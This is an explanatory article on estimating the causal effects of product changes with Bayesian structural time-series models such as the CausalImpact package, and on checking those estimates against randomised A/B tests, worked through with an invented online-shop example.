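# Validating Bayesian structural time-series estimates of causal effects against randomised A/B tests

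## Two ways to measure the effect of a product change

A company that changes its product usually wants to know how the change affected a metric such as orders, sign-ups or hours of use. The most trusted way to find out is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users or other units to the old or new version. Where a company cannot run one, its analysts often forecast how the metric would have moved without the change and compare the forecast with what happened. One way to make the forecast is with a Bayesian structural time-series (BSTS) model, which adds up a trend, a seasonal pattern and a regression on related series, and gives a probability distribution for the result. *Inferring Causal Impact Using Bayesian Structural Time-Series Models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, sets out the method and presents CausalImpact, an open-source package for the R programming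 language that runs it. The forecast relies on assumptions that random assignment makes unnecessary, so its estimates are worth comparing with A/B test results wherever both exist.

### The quantity to estimate

An online shop replaces its checkout page and receives 4,730 orders in the next four weeks (the numbers in this example are invented). The effect of the new page is the difference between this total and the counterfactual, which is the number of orders the shop would have received in the same four weeks with the old page. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. If it was 4,400, the new page brought in 330 extra orders, a lift of 7.5%, where lift is the effect as a percentage of the counterfactual. Analysts call the four weeks after the switch the post-period. The pre-period is the time before the switch, which they use to work out the normal pattern of orders.

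The 330 orders are an effect on the treated, meaning the effect on those who actually got the change. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, write $Y_i(1)$ for what user $i$ does with a new feature, $Y_i(0)$ for what the same user does without it, and $D_i = 1$ for users who have it. The average effect on the treated is then

$$ATT = E[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \mid D_i = 1],$$

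while the average treatment effect drops the condition and covers everybody. If the shop gives the new page to every visitor, the two are the same. They can come apart when people choose for themselves, because those who opt in may gain more (or less) from a feature than the rest would. With a time series there is one such difference for each day of the post-period, and the analyst can add them up.

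### How an A/B test estimates it

Suppose the shop had tested the page first. Over four weeks 100,000 people visit, and the software randomly assigns each of them to the old page or the new one with equal probability. Of the 50,000 who see the old page, 2,000 place an order, or 4.0%. Of the 50,000 who see the new page, 2,150 do, or 4.3%. The estimated effect is 0.3 percentage points, or 150 extra orders among the people who saw the new page. This is again a lift of 7.5%.

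Another flip of the 100,000 coins would have given a slightly different answer. The usual measure of that wobble is the standard error, which for two order rates $p_1$ and $p_0$ in groups of size $n_1$ and $n_0$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}} \approx 0.126 \text{ percentage points.}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 0.05 to 0.55 points, or from 26 to 274 orders. The test on 100,000 people shows that the page probably helps, but not whether the lift is nearer 1% or 14%. Anyone who checks a forecast against an A/B test is therefore comparing it with an estimate that is itself uncertain.

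The comparison is fair because the coin flip doesn't depend on anything about the visitor. Regular customers, people on slow phones and people with a discount code land in both groups in nearly equal shares, and so do people who differ in ways the shop has never measured. Payday falls on the same date for both groups. The order rate on the old page is therefore a good stand-in for what the new-page group would have done with the old page. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) states formally that, under random allocation, each group's observed average and the difference between the two are unbiased estimates, meaning they are right on average over all the ways the coins could have fallen. Self-selection doesn't guarantee this. In the Windows data that Young and Dillon study, the devices whose owners had switched on a new feature were already in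 heavier use than the others, so a plain comparison would mix that difference with the effect of the feature.

More data narrows the interval, but not always at the same rate. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) uses experiments at YouTube to show that extra days narrow it less when the same users return each day and behave much as they did before.

### Why before-and-after fails, and what a control series adds

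Now suppose the shop skipped the test and gave everybody the new page on 1 November. It received 4,000 orders in the four weeks before and 4,730 in the four weeks after. A before-and-after comparison would put the page's effect at 730 orders, a lift of 18%. That is more than twice the true figure, because 400 of those orders came from Christmas shopping. The error can also change the sign of the estimate. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of an organisation whose results were already improving when it introduced a new system. Its average result was higher after the launch than before, but lower than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued, so the system did harm.

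A longer pre-period deals with some of this, because with three years of orders the analyst can see that November is always busy and allow for it. But past orders can't reveal a postal strike or a tax cut that arrives in the same week as the new page. For that the analyst needs a control series, which is a time series that helps to predict the metric and is not affected by the change. Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026) write in *Are We in Control?* that a good control captures events after the change that the earlier trend alone could not predict.

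Suppose the shop has a sister site in a neighbouring country that kept the old page, and that site's orders rose 10%, from 2,000 to 2,200. If the home market would also have grown 10% with the old page, the counterfactual is 4,400 orders and the estimated effect is the correct 330.

The estimate depends on that assumption. If a rival had closed in the home market only and sent the shop 100 extra orders, the sister site's orders would not have reflected this, and the analyst would have wrongly included those 100 in a total effect of 430. Someone who assumed that both sites would gain the same *number* of orders would subtract 200 from 730 and report 530. Pre-period data can help to choose the right adjustment. If every extra order on the sister site has gone with two extra orders at home in the past, 200 more on the sister site suggest 400 more at home. A regression on control series estimates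 this kind of ratio, but the analyst must still assume that the ratio holds after the change.

### BSTS and its neighbours

Several methods estimate the missing series. Wilder and Zhou sort the older ones by how many untreated units the analyst has.

When there is no control group, an interrupted time series continues the metric's own earlier trend and treats the continuation as the counterfactual. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) apply this method to Italy's ban on smoking in public places. They find an 11% fall in hospital admissions for acute coronary events, but warn that a new diagnostic test, which hospitals were adopting over the same years, might be a confounder.

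Difference-in-differences is the standard choice when there is one untreated unit or group. As *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains, the simplest version needs only four averages (each group, before and after) and subtracts the change in the untreated group from the change in the treated one. This calculation gave 530 for the shop, and it is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the product change. Parallel trends beforehand are encouraging but do not prove this, because the trends can still diverge afterwards, as *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out.

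Synthetic control is used when there are many untreated units but none is a good match alone. The classic application estimated the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. *Bayesian Synthetic Control with a Soft Simplex Constraint* (2025) explains why the obvious comparisons fail there: the region's own past predates a wider Spanish downturn, and the rest of Spain had a different kind of economy. A weighted average of other regions comes closer. In the original method, the weights are positive and sum to one, which *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) explains as a guard against extrapolation. The restriction also means that the average can never exceed the largest value being averaged, so no weighted average of sister sites with 2,000 orders each can match a home market with 4,000.

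BSTS drops that restriction. It fits a coefficient for each control series to the pre-period data, with a prior that favours leaving most series out, and models trend and seasonality alongside. Brodersen and colleagues present it as a generalisation of difference-in-differences. They argue that analysts using the older design often treat successive days as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow, and that most look at only two points in time and so miss how an effect builds up or fades. Schaffe-Odeleye, Takanashi and colleagues (2026) object in *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* that CausalImpact defines the effect only implicitly, as the gap between the data and the model's forecast, and that it often needs control series to produce stable forecasts. Any error in the forecast becomes an error in the estimated effect.

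### Two kinds of interval

An A/B test usually comes with a confidence interval and a BSTS analysis with a credible interval, and the two intervals mean different things even though they look alike on a chart.

*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) defines a 95% confidence interval by the procedure that produces it. If the shop ran the same experiment many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The true effect is a fixed number, but the interval varies by chance, so this definition does not allow the shop to say that the effect has a 95% probability of lying between 26 and 274 orders, although most people would like to read it that way. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* concedes that statistics professors around the world try to teach this point and largely fail.

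A credible interval does permit that reading. If a BSTS analysis of the November launch gives 330 extra orders with a 95% credible interval from 80 to 580, there is a 95% probability that the effect lies in that range, given the model, the data and the prior (what the analyst assumed before seeing the data). Because the probability depends heavily on these conditions, a model that omits the rival's closure can put 95% probability on a range that misses the true effect. Checking whether such intervals contain the true effect 95% of the time, a property known as coverage, requires many cases.

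The two methods also differ in where their uncertainty comes from. In the A/B test, it comes mostly from which visitors landed in which group, and it shrinks as visitors accumulate. The forecast is uncertain because the series could have taken many paths without the change. Brodersen and colleagues show that the interval around each day's effect widens over the post-period, as the forecast gets further from the data that support it.

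### When a company cannot randomise

In *Causal attribution in an era of big time-series data*, Brodersen calls the randomised experiment "the golden path". Few people who use BSTS would disagree, and they use it because something prevents them from running such an experiment.

Often the change reaches everybody at once. Uber cites an email campaign open to all customers in a market, which leaves no randomised control group. Advertisers can sometimes assign whole regions at random in a geo experiment, but Brodersen and colleagues note that many campaigns run in only one country and cover all of it, leaving no region there as a control. Such campaigns also run across several online and offline channels, and nobody can record which individuals saw them.

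In other cases, the company does not decide who gets the change. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) describes how a company that ships a feature in a new version of its phone app has to wait for the app store to approve the version and for users to install it. For privacy reasons, Hayward and Hu at the meditation company Calm could not always track who saw a search advertisement or assign individuals to see it, so they used CausalImpact instead (*Bayesian Power Analysis at Calm with Google's Causal Impact Library*). Companies also avoid some experiments they could run. Uber, for example, does not want to delay customers' meals on purpose to learn how delays affect their later orders.

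Network infrastructure can rule out random assignment or make the results of a randomised test misleading. The equipment ruled out random assignment when Twitter (2022) moved whole countries to faster servers. Spang and colleagues were able to randomise a cap on video bitrates at Netflix, but capped and uncapped streams shared the same crowded links, so the uncapped streams could use the bandwidth that the capped ones freed. As a result, capped traffic appeared to have 5% lower throughput, even though capping reduces congestion when the company applies it widely.

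Often the change has already launched without a control group. When a manager asks months later what it achieved, the only evidence is the time series.

### Why the check needs a randomised answer

Someone who predicts December's orders in November can check the forecast by counting the orders in January. A counterfactual forecast of what December's orders would have been with the old page can't be checked this way, because the shop changed the page. Young and Dillon draw this contrast between prediction and causal estimation, and say that estimates of causal effects typically have no ground truth to compare against. A close fit in the pre-period shows that the model can follow the series while nothing changes, but it can't show that the new page caused the gap between forecast and actual orders after the launch.

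Randomisation avoids the problem for groups, but not for a single person. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) describes the other methods as substituting assumptions for the missing data. A company that has run an A/B test on a change can set the control group aside, apply the BSTS model to the remaining data, and see whether the two estimates match. According to *CausalImpact* (2014), the post announcing Google's package, Google had made a similar check, applying its models where a randomised experiment was available to see how close the estimates would have been without the experiment's controls.

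Companies need the forecast when they cannot run a randomised test, so it can only be checked against one in cases where it isn't needed. The effect of changing a checkout page, which a shop can test on half its visitors, may be much easier to estimate than the effect of a national campaign in the weeks before Christmas, with few control series and competitors who react. How far a good result for the checkout page applies to the campaign depends on how similar the series are and whether the controls are as free from the effects of the intervention.

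## How the model forecasts what would have happened

To forecast how many orders the shop would have received in November with the old page, a BSTS model uses the shop's past orders, the control series from before and after the switch, and the analyst's priors for the model's parameters. Brodersen and colleagues combine these in a state-space model, which separates the observed data from a hidden state that changes over time. Here, the observed data are the daily order counts, and the hidden state includes the underlying level of demand and the size of the weekend dip, which the analyst has to infer.

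### Observation and state

Two equations define the model. The observation equation links the metric to the hidden state:

$$y_t = Z_t^{\top}\alpha_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the metric on day $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the state, a vector (a list of numbers), and $Z_t$ is a vector of weights of the same length. The product $Z_t^{\top}\alpha_t$ multiplies each part of the state by its weight and adds up the results. The term $\varepsilon_t$ is noise that affects only day $t$ and is normally distributed around zero with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.

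The state equation describes how the state moves from one day to the next:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = T_t\,\alpha_t + R_t\,\eta_t$$

The matrix $T_t$ turns today's state into tomorrow's expected state, $\eta_t$ holds the random changes (also normal around zero), and $R_t$ assigns each change to the part of the state it affects. Scott (2017) points out in *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package* that the entries of $Z_t$, $T_t$ and $R_t$ are often ones and zeros that the analyst fixes in advance. Scott is a co-author of the 2015 paper and wrote bsts, the R package that does the computing for CausalImpact.

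The model needs both kinds of noise because surprises differ in how long they last. If the shop gets 20 fewer orders on Tuesday because of a storm and Wednesday is normal again, the loss belongs in $\varepsilon_t$. If a rival closes and the shop gets 20 more orders a day from then on, the gain belongs in $\eta_t$, because every later day starts from the new state. Nobody can tell on the day itself which kind of surprise it was, but the following days usually show which it was.

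### Level and slope

The simplest useful state is a single number, the local level $\mu_t$:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \eta_{\mu,t}, \qquad \eta_{\mu,t} \sim N(0, \sigma_\mu^2)$$

The level is a random walk, so it moves up or down by a random amount each day. Scott describes this model as a compromise between two extremes. If $\sigma_\mu^2$ is zero, the level never moves and the best forecast for tomorrow is the average of all past days. If $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is zero, every change lasts and the best forecast is today's figure. In between, the best forecast is a weighted average in which older days count for less. Suppose the one-day noise has a standard deviation of 10 orders and the level moves by about 1 order a day. In a long series, today's figure then gets a weight of roughly 10%, and the figure from a week ago gets half that.

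Since the changes in the level average zero, this model's forecast is a flat line at the last estimated level. The uncertainty around the line keeps growing, because the level's variance after $t$ days is $t\sigma_\mu^2$.

A business that grows steadily needs a slope as well. The local linear trend adds $\delta_t$, the amount by which the level should rise between day $t$ and day $t+1$:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \delta_t + \eta_{\mu,t}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \eta_{\delta,t}$$

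In the general notation the state is now the pair $(\mu_t, \delta_t)$ and the matrices are

$$Z_t = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_t = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The slope doesn't affect today's orders directly, because its entry in $Z_t$ is zero. The top row of $T_t$ adds the slope to tomorrow's level.

Because the slope is itself a random walk, the model adapts quickly when growth speeds up or slows down. That is useful for next week's forecast and harmful for next year's. Scott fitted the model to five years of daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index and forecast the next 360 days. The forecast error was so wide that it included a small chance of the index closing near zero. A modified slope avoids this:

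$$\delta_{t+1} = D + \rho(\delta_t - D) + \eta_{\delta,t}, \qquad |\rho| < 1$$

Here $D$ is the long-run slope and $\rho$ sets how slowly the current slope returns to it. With $\rho = 0.9$, a slope that is 2 orders a day above $D$ should be 1.8 above it tomorrow and 1.62 the day after. On the same share index, this version gave nearly the same central forecast with far more plausible error bars.

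### Seasonality

For a repeating pattern, the model adds a seasonal effect $\gamma_t$:

$$\gamma_{t+1} = -\sum_{s=0}^{S-2}\gamma_{t-s} + \eta_{\gamma,t}$$

$S$ is the number of seasons in a cycle, so a day-of-week pattern has $S = 7$, and the sum runs over the latest six effects. If the effects for Monday to Saturday are $-6$, $-8$, $-4$, $-2$, $+3$ and $+7$ orders, they add up to $-10$, so the expected effect for Sunday is $+10$ and the week sums to zero. Without this condition, the pattern and the level would be impossible to separate, because adding 5 orders to every day's effect and subtracting 5 from the level would give exactly the same fit. The noise term $\eta_{\gamma,t}$ lets the pattern change slowly, for instance if more people start ordering at weekends.

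A model can include several seasonal patterns at once. For daily data, Brodersen and colleagues suggest a weekly pattern plus an annual one with 52 seasons, where the annual effect changes only when a new week begins.

### Regression on control series

Level, slope and season all come from the shop's own past, so only the control series can reflect events after the switch. They enter through a regression. With a level, a seasonal pattern and $J$ control series, the observation equation becomes

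$$y_t = \mu_t + \gamma_t + \beta^{\top}x_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $x_t$ lists the values of the control series on day $t$ and $\beta$ lists their coefficients. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in the metric that goes with a change of one unit in series $j$. For the shop and its sister site, the coefficient is 2, because two extra orders at home have gone with each extra order on the sister site.

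The regression uses same-day values, and the model does not estimate lags. If the sister site tends to lead the home market by two days, the analyst has to find that out and shift the series before fitting.

Coefficients can be fixed, as above, or they can drift. A drifting coefficient follows its own random walk:

$$\beta_{j,t+1} = \beta_{j,t} + \eta_{\beta,j,t}, \qquad \eta_{\beta,j,t} \sim N(0, \sigma_{\beta_j}^2)$$

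A coefficient that changes over time suits a sister site that is gaining customers faster than the home market, so that the old ratio of 2 gradually falls. However, it makes the forecast less certain. Each day's orders help to correct the coefficient during the pre-period, but correcting it in the post-period would require the orders that would have occurred without the intervention, which nobody observed. Brodersen and colleagues recommend fixed coefficients when the relationship has been stable, partly because these make it practical to choose among tens or hundreds of candidate series. The local level can still absorb gradual changes that the controls miss.

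### Choosing among the controls

A company may have 100 candidate series and a pre-period of only 70 days. An ordinary regression with that many coefficients could match the pre-period perfectly and still forecast badly, because it would fit the noise. BSTS addresses this with a spike-and-slab prior. The prior gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero (the spike), which leaves that series out of the model. If the series is included, its coefficient has a wide normal prior (the slab).

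Let $\varrho_j$ be 1 if series $j$ is in and 0 if it is out, and let $\pi_j$ be the prior probability that it is in. The prior probability of any particular set of controls is then

$$\prod_{\text{series in}} \pi_j \;\times \prod_{\text{series out}} (1-\pi_j).$$

Brodersen and colleagues ask the analyst for one number, the expected model size $M$, instead of 100 separate probabilities. $M$ is the number of series the analyst expects to matter, and every $\pi_j$ is set to $M/J$. If the analyst expects 3 of 100 series to matter, each starts with a 3% chance of being included. An analyst who is sure about a series can set its probability to 1 to force it in or to 0 to keep it out.

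For the series that are in, the slab is

$$\beta_\varrho \mid \sigma_\varepsilon^2 \sim N\!\left(b_\varrho,\ \sigma_\varepsilon^2\left(\Sigma_\varrho^{-1}\right)^{-1}\right), \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{g}{n}\left\{wX^{\top}X + (1-w)\,\mathrm{diag}(X^{\top}X)\right\}.$$

The subscript $\varrho$ restricts each vector or matrix to the series included in the regression. The vector $b$ is the prior guess for the coefficients, usually zero, so the prior pulls them towards zero and can bias the forecast if the pull is strong. $X$ is the table of control values over the $n$ days of the pre-period, and $g$ is the strength of the pull, in days' worth of data. The term with $\mathrm{diag}$, which keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, ensures that the prior is a proper distribution even when some controls duplicate each other. The paper's defaults are $g = 1$ and $w = 1/2$. The software's default pull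 is weaker. *Create a spike and slab prior for use with lm.spike*, the help page for the function that bsts uses here, lists a default weight of 0.01, and CausalImpact does not change it.

The pre-period data then raise or lower the probability that the model includes each series. In Scott's example, the model predicts weekly first-time claims for unemployment benefit in the United States, and the candidate series are Google searches. With an expected model size of 1, the search term "unemployment office" had a high probability of inclusion. With an expected size of 5, "Idaho unemployment" did too, but the larger model predicted no better.

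Analysts often use the lasso to pick a short list of predictors and then forecast as if the list were certain. BSTS averages its forecasts over many possible lists. Suppose two sister sites tracked the home market equally well before the switch, and either one is enough for the forecast. About half of the simulated forecasts will use the first site and half the second. As long as the two sites move together, the choice makes no difference. If one rises by 10% in November and the other stays flat, the forecasts split into two groups and the credible interval widens to cover both. Choosing one site in advance would have hidden this uncertainty. Averaging cannot help if an event such as the rival's closure changes how the home market relates to all the controls.

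### Drawing the counterfactual

No formula gives the distribution of the counterfactual directly, so Brodersen and colleagues simulate it. They use a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that draws one group of unknowns at random while holding the others at their current values, then moves on to the next group. Before sampling starts, the package marks every value of the metric after the pre-period as missing, as Brodersen's source code shows. Orders placed on the new page therefore do not affect the model that estimates what would have happened without it. The calculation then has four steps.

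1. **Draw the states.** Given current values for the variances and coefficients, the algorithm draws a complete path for the level, and for the slope and seasonal effects if the model has them. It uses the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden state through noisy observations, to find which paths fit the data.
2. **Draw the parameters.** Given that path, the size of the day-to-day movements in the level shows how fast it drifts, and the algorithm draws a new drift variance accordingly. It then subtracts the level and seasonal effects from the orders and uses the controls to explain the remainder. It goes through the series one at a time and draws each one in or out, given which others are in. Scott (2025), in *Bayesian Structural Time Series*, the current manual for bsts, lists this stochastic search as the standard method. New coefficients and a new noise variance follow.
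3. **Simulate the counterfactual.** With one set of states and parameters in hand, the algorithm runs the model forward through the post-period. It inserts the actual November values of the control series and adds fresh random noise to the state and to each day's orders.
4. **Subtract.** The actual orders minus the simulated orders give one possible version of the effect.

The algorithm alternates between the first two steps many times and discards the early rounds because they still depend on where it started. The draws from the remaining rounds represent the joint uncertainty about states, coefficients and the choice of controls. Brodersen and colleagues report that 10,000 rounds with 500 time points and ten controls took less than 30 seconds on an ordinary computer.

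Each simulated counterfactual is a whole path through the post-period, which keeps the correlation between days. If the level in one simulation drifts upwards in the first week, it tends to stay high for the rest of the month, so the daily errors accumulate instead of cancelling. Treating each day's uncertainty as independent would make the interval for the monthly total much too narrow.

### Daily, cumulative and average effects

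Let $n$ be the last day of the pre-period and $\tilde{y}_t^{(k)}$ the counterfactual for day $t$ in simulation $k$. The pointwise effect, or effect on a single day, is

$$\phi_t^{(k)} = y_t - \tilde{y}_t^{(k)}.$$

The cumulative effect up to day $t$ adds these up, and the running average divides the sum by the number of days:

$$\sum_{t'=n+1}^{t}\phi_{t'}^{(k)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{t-n}\sum_{t'=n+1}^{t}\phi_{t'}^{(k)}$$

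The analyst computes the chosen summary in every simulation and looks at the spread of the results. With 1,000 simulated totals, a 95% credible interval leaves out the 25 lowest and the 25 highest.

A cumulative effect makes sense for a flow, a quantity that builds up over time, such as orders or sign-ups, but not for a stock, a quantity that exists at a point in time, such as the total number of subscribers. Suppose a new feature brings in 100 extra subscribers on its first day, all of whom stay, and brings in no more after that. The subscriber total is 100 higher on each of the next 28 days. Adding up the daily differences gives 2,800 because it counts each of those 100 people 28 times.

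The running average correctly gives 100 here, and it works for flows too, but it depends more on the length of the post-period. If a campaign brings in 500 extra orders in its first two weeks and none later, the cumulative effect stays at 500. The average is about 36 orders a day after two weeks and 18 after four, and it keeps falling towards zero.

### The package's own example

The tutorial that comes with CausalImpact, *An R package for causal inference using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen and Hauser, 2025), tests the method on artificial data with a known effect. It creates a control series $x_t$ of 100 points that wanders slowly, and a metric equal to $1.2x_t$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. From point 71 onwards it adds 10 to the metric. The first 70 points are the pre-period and the last 30 are the post-period. With default settings the package gives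 these results:

| | Average per point | Total over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 117 | 3,511 |
| Forecast without the change | 107 | 3,196 |
| Estimated effect | 11 | 315 |
| 95% credible interval | 9.8 to 11 | 294.5 to 336 |
| True effect | 10 | 300 |

The averages are rounded, which makes the estimate look worse than it is. Dividing the totals by 30 gives an effect of 10.5 with an interval from 9.8 to 11.2. The estimate is therefore 5% too high, and the true value is inside the interval, near its lower end. (The text under the tutorial's table gives the observed and forecast averages as 99 and 89, which doesn't match the table.)

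The standard deviation of the estimated total is 10.74. If the noise on each point were the only source of uncertainty, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$. The rest comes from uncertainty about the coefficient, the level and the size of the noise.

This is about the easiest case the method could face. The control series fully determines the metric apart from the noise, the coefficient stays at 1.2, and the effect is ten times the size of the noise. The test therefore mainly checks for faults in the software, and the method's success here is little evidence of how it would perform on a metric whose relationship with its controls is only approximate.

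The summary also reports a posterior probability of 99.9% that there was an effect, with a p-value of 0.00101. This p-value is about one in 990, close to the smallest that 1,000 simulations can produce, so a stronger effect would have given much the same number. In the reference manual for the current version, *Inferring Causal Effects using Bayesian Structural Time-Series Models*, Brodersen and Hauser (2025) add that the p-value is one-sided, whereas checking whether the interval includes zero is a two-sided test. The p-value can therefore fall below 5% when the 95% interval still includes zero, which makes the interval the better choice for comparison with a two-sided A/B test.

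### Defaults that affect the answer

By default, CausalImpact builds a much simpler model than the full one. It has a local level and a regression with fixed coefficients, but no slope or seasonal pattern. Without control series, its counterfactual is a flat line. The upper part of this table lists the defaults from the manual for version 1.4.1 (September 2025). The lower part lists values that Brodersen wrote into the source code. Users can change these values only by supplying their own bsts model or editing the code.

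| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `prior.level.sd` | 0.01 | Prior guess for the daily drift of the level, in standard deviations of the metric |
| `nseasons` | 1 | No seasonal pattern (7 adds a day-of-week pattern to daily data) |
| `dynamic.regression` | FALSE | Fixed coefficients |
| `standardize.data` | TRUE | Rescales every series by its pre-period mean and standard deviation |
| `niter` | 1,000 | Number of draws |
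| Weight of the drift guess | 32 | Counts as much as 32 observations |
| Expected model size | 3 | Number of controls expected to matter |
| Expected $R^2$ | 0.8 | Share of the metric's variance that the controls should explain |
| Weight of the $R^2$ guess | 50 | Counts as much as 50 observations |

The first setting matters most. If the shop's daily orders had a standard deviation of 20 in the pre-period, the default of 0.01 would amount to a guess that the level drifts by 0.2 orders a day. Brodersen and Hauser consider 0.01 typical for stable data that the controls explain well, such as web searches or sales in large quantities. When in doubt, they recommend 0.1 as the safer choice, but warn that the intervals may become unrealistically wide. For the shop, 0.1 means a drift of 2 orders a day. If the data left these guesses unchanged, drift alone would give the four-week counterfactual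 total a standard deviation of about 18 orders at 0.01 and about 176 at 0.1. The estimated effect was 330 orders, so the choice could decide whether the interval includes zero.

Brodersen and colleagues used the looser value in both their simulations and their advertising application, setting the prior guess at 0.1 standard deviations with the same weight of 32 observations. They describe it as a guess for a variance, but a figure in standard deviations of the metric only makes sense as a guess for a standard deviation. Anyone who cites the paper's results to support an analysis with default settings is using a prior that holds the model's level about ten times more tightly than the paper's did.

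The guess about $R^2$ can also make intervals too narrow. It implies that the noise variance is 20% of the variance of the metric, and it counts as much as 50 days of data. Suppose the pre-period has 70 days and the controls really explain only 40% of the variance, so that the noise should be 60%. Ignoring the drift of the level, the combined estimate is roughly

$$\frac{50 \times 0.2 + 70 \times 0.6}{50 + 70} \approx 0.43.$$

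The model would understate the noise variance by more than a quarter. If the controls explain nearly all the variation in the outcome, the same prior makes the model overstate it. The prior matters much less when the pre-period is several hundred days long.

With an expected model size of 3, selection only begins once there are more than a couple of candidates. If a user supplies one or two controls, every draw includes them, because $M/J$ is then above 1. Turning on drifting coefficients also keeps every control in the model, because the source code then puts the controls into a separate component without a spike-and-slab prior. The manual does not mention this. Brodersen and Hauser advise against combining drifting coefficients with a drifting level in many cases, because the model then has too many ways to explain the same movement.

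A model with a day-of-week pattern needs a row for every day. Brodersen notes in a code comment that the package replaces dates with plain numbers before fitting and so cannot fill in missing days. If the shop's data omit a public holiday, the next day's row takes its place, and the day-of-week pattern is one day out from then on. Entering the holiday as a missing value in the metric avoids this, but the control series must have an actual value for that day.

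### Time-based regression

For geo experiments, Google also uses a much simpler model. Kerman, Wang and Vaver (2017), in *Estimating Ad Effectiveness using Geo Experiments in a Time-Based Regression Framework*, argue that CausalImpact has more flexibility and complexity than these experiments require. Their method adds up the metric over all treated regions to get $y_t$ and over all control regions to get $x_t$, then fits a straight line to the pre-period:

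$$y_t = \alpha + \beta x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed intercept, unlike the state vector $\alpha_t$ earlier, and the noise is independent across days. The fitted line converts the control regions' later figures into a counterfactual for the treated regions. As in BSTS, the analyst subtracts this counterfactual from the observed figures and adds up the differences. The sum can include a cooldown period after the campaign ends, to count purchases by customers who saw an advertisement and bought later.

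The method is Bayesian too, but it uses a noninformative prior, one that adds as little as possible to the data. The cumulative effect then follows a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, and needs no simulation. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise is known, the variance of the total effect $\Delta$ over $T$ days is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta \mid \sigma) = T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + X^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\beta) + 2TX\,\mathrm{Cov}(\alpha,\beta) + T\sigma^2,$$

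where $X$ is the sum of the control figures over those days. The first three terms are uncertainty about the line, and a longer pre-period shrinks them. The last is daily noise. BSTS would add a term for the drift of the level, but in time-based regression the relationship between treated and control regions stays the same throughout.

The model leaves out drift, the slope and the seasonal pattern, and it cannot choose among controls because it treats all control regions as one series. Brodersen and colleagues had criticised this kind of regression two years earlier. They regard it as a special case of their own model, unsuited to forecasting more than a few steps ahead because it ignores the dependence between successive days.

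Whether the model needs a trend or seasonal component depends on where the controls come from. When an experiment randomly splits 200 regions into two halves, both halves have the same Christmas season and the same postal strikes, so the control total already contains most of what those components would add. Brodersen and colleagues reasoned similarly when they left them out of their advertising analysis. The argument is much weaker for a national launch with search volumes as the only controls, because the gap between the metric and the fitted line may not stay constant. It is also weaker for an experiment with one treated region and one control. Kerman and colleagues allow this design but expect a poorer fit with so few regions.

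Google has since dropped the assumption about the noise. Its geo-experiment tool, Meridian GeoX, fits the same straight line by ordinary least squares, using the average per region instead of the total, according to the tool's documentation, *Time-based regression*. Unlike BSTS, GeoX does not allow a negative $\beta$, so it cannot give a negative weight to a control group that moves in the opposite direction to the treated one. GeoX measures uncertainty with placebo tests, which show how large an "effect" the method finds where there was no campaign.

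## Why the forecast and the A/B test can give different answers

Suppose a BSTS analysis of the November launch gives a lift of 4%, while an earlier A/B test of the same checkout page gave 7.5%. It is tempting to treat the missing 3.5 points as the error of the forecast, but the gap has three parts:

$$\hat\tau_F - \hat\tau_A = \underbrace{(\hat\tau_F - \tau_F)}_{\text{error in the forecast}} + \underbrace{(\tau_F - \tau_A)}_{\text{difference in estimand}} - \underbrace{(\hat\tau_A - \tau_A)}_{\text{error in the test}}$$

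Here $\hat\tau_F$ and $\hat\tau_A$ are the estimates from the forecast and the A/B test, and $\tau_F$ and $\tau_A$ are the true values of their estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity an analyst sets out to measure, including which effect, on whom and over what time. If the true effect on orders was 4.5% for the launch and 5.5% for the page among the test's users, the forecast is only half a percentage point too low. One point of the gap is a real difference between those two effects, and two points are chance error in the test. The parts of the gap can also cancel, so the two estimates may agree even when both are wrong about the launch.

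### When the change affects a control series

A forecast that is too low makes the estimated effect too high by the same amount. Small forecast errors matter because the counterfactual is much larger than the effect. For the shop, a forecast 1% below the true counterfactual overstates the effect by 44 orders, or 13% of the true effect of 330.

BSTS relies on control series that the change leaves alone. Let $\tau$ be the true effect on the metric, $\beta$ the coefficient of a control series, and $s$ the amount by which the change moves that series. The forecast moves by $\beta s$, so

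$$\text{estimated effect} = \tau - \beta s.$$

Suppose happy customers recommend the shop to friends across the border, which brings the sister site 20 extra orders. The coefficient is 2, so the forecast is 40 too high and the estimated effect is 290. Brodersen and colleagues give the example of an American advertising campaign that also reaches Canada. An analyst who used Canada as a control would underestimate the campaign's effect. If the new page instead takes 20 orders away from the sister site, $s$ is $-20$ and the estimated effect is 370. Both errors change sign if the coefficient is negative.

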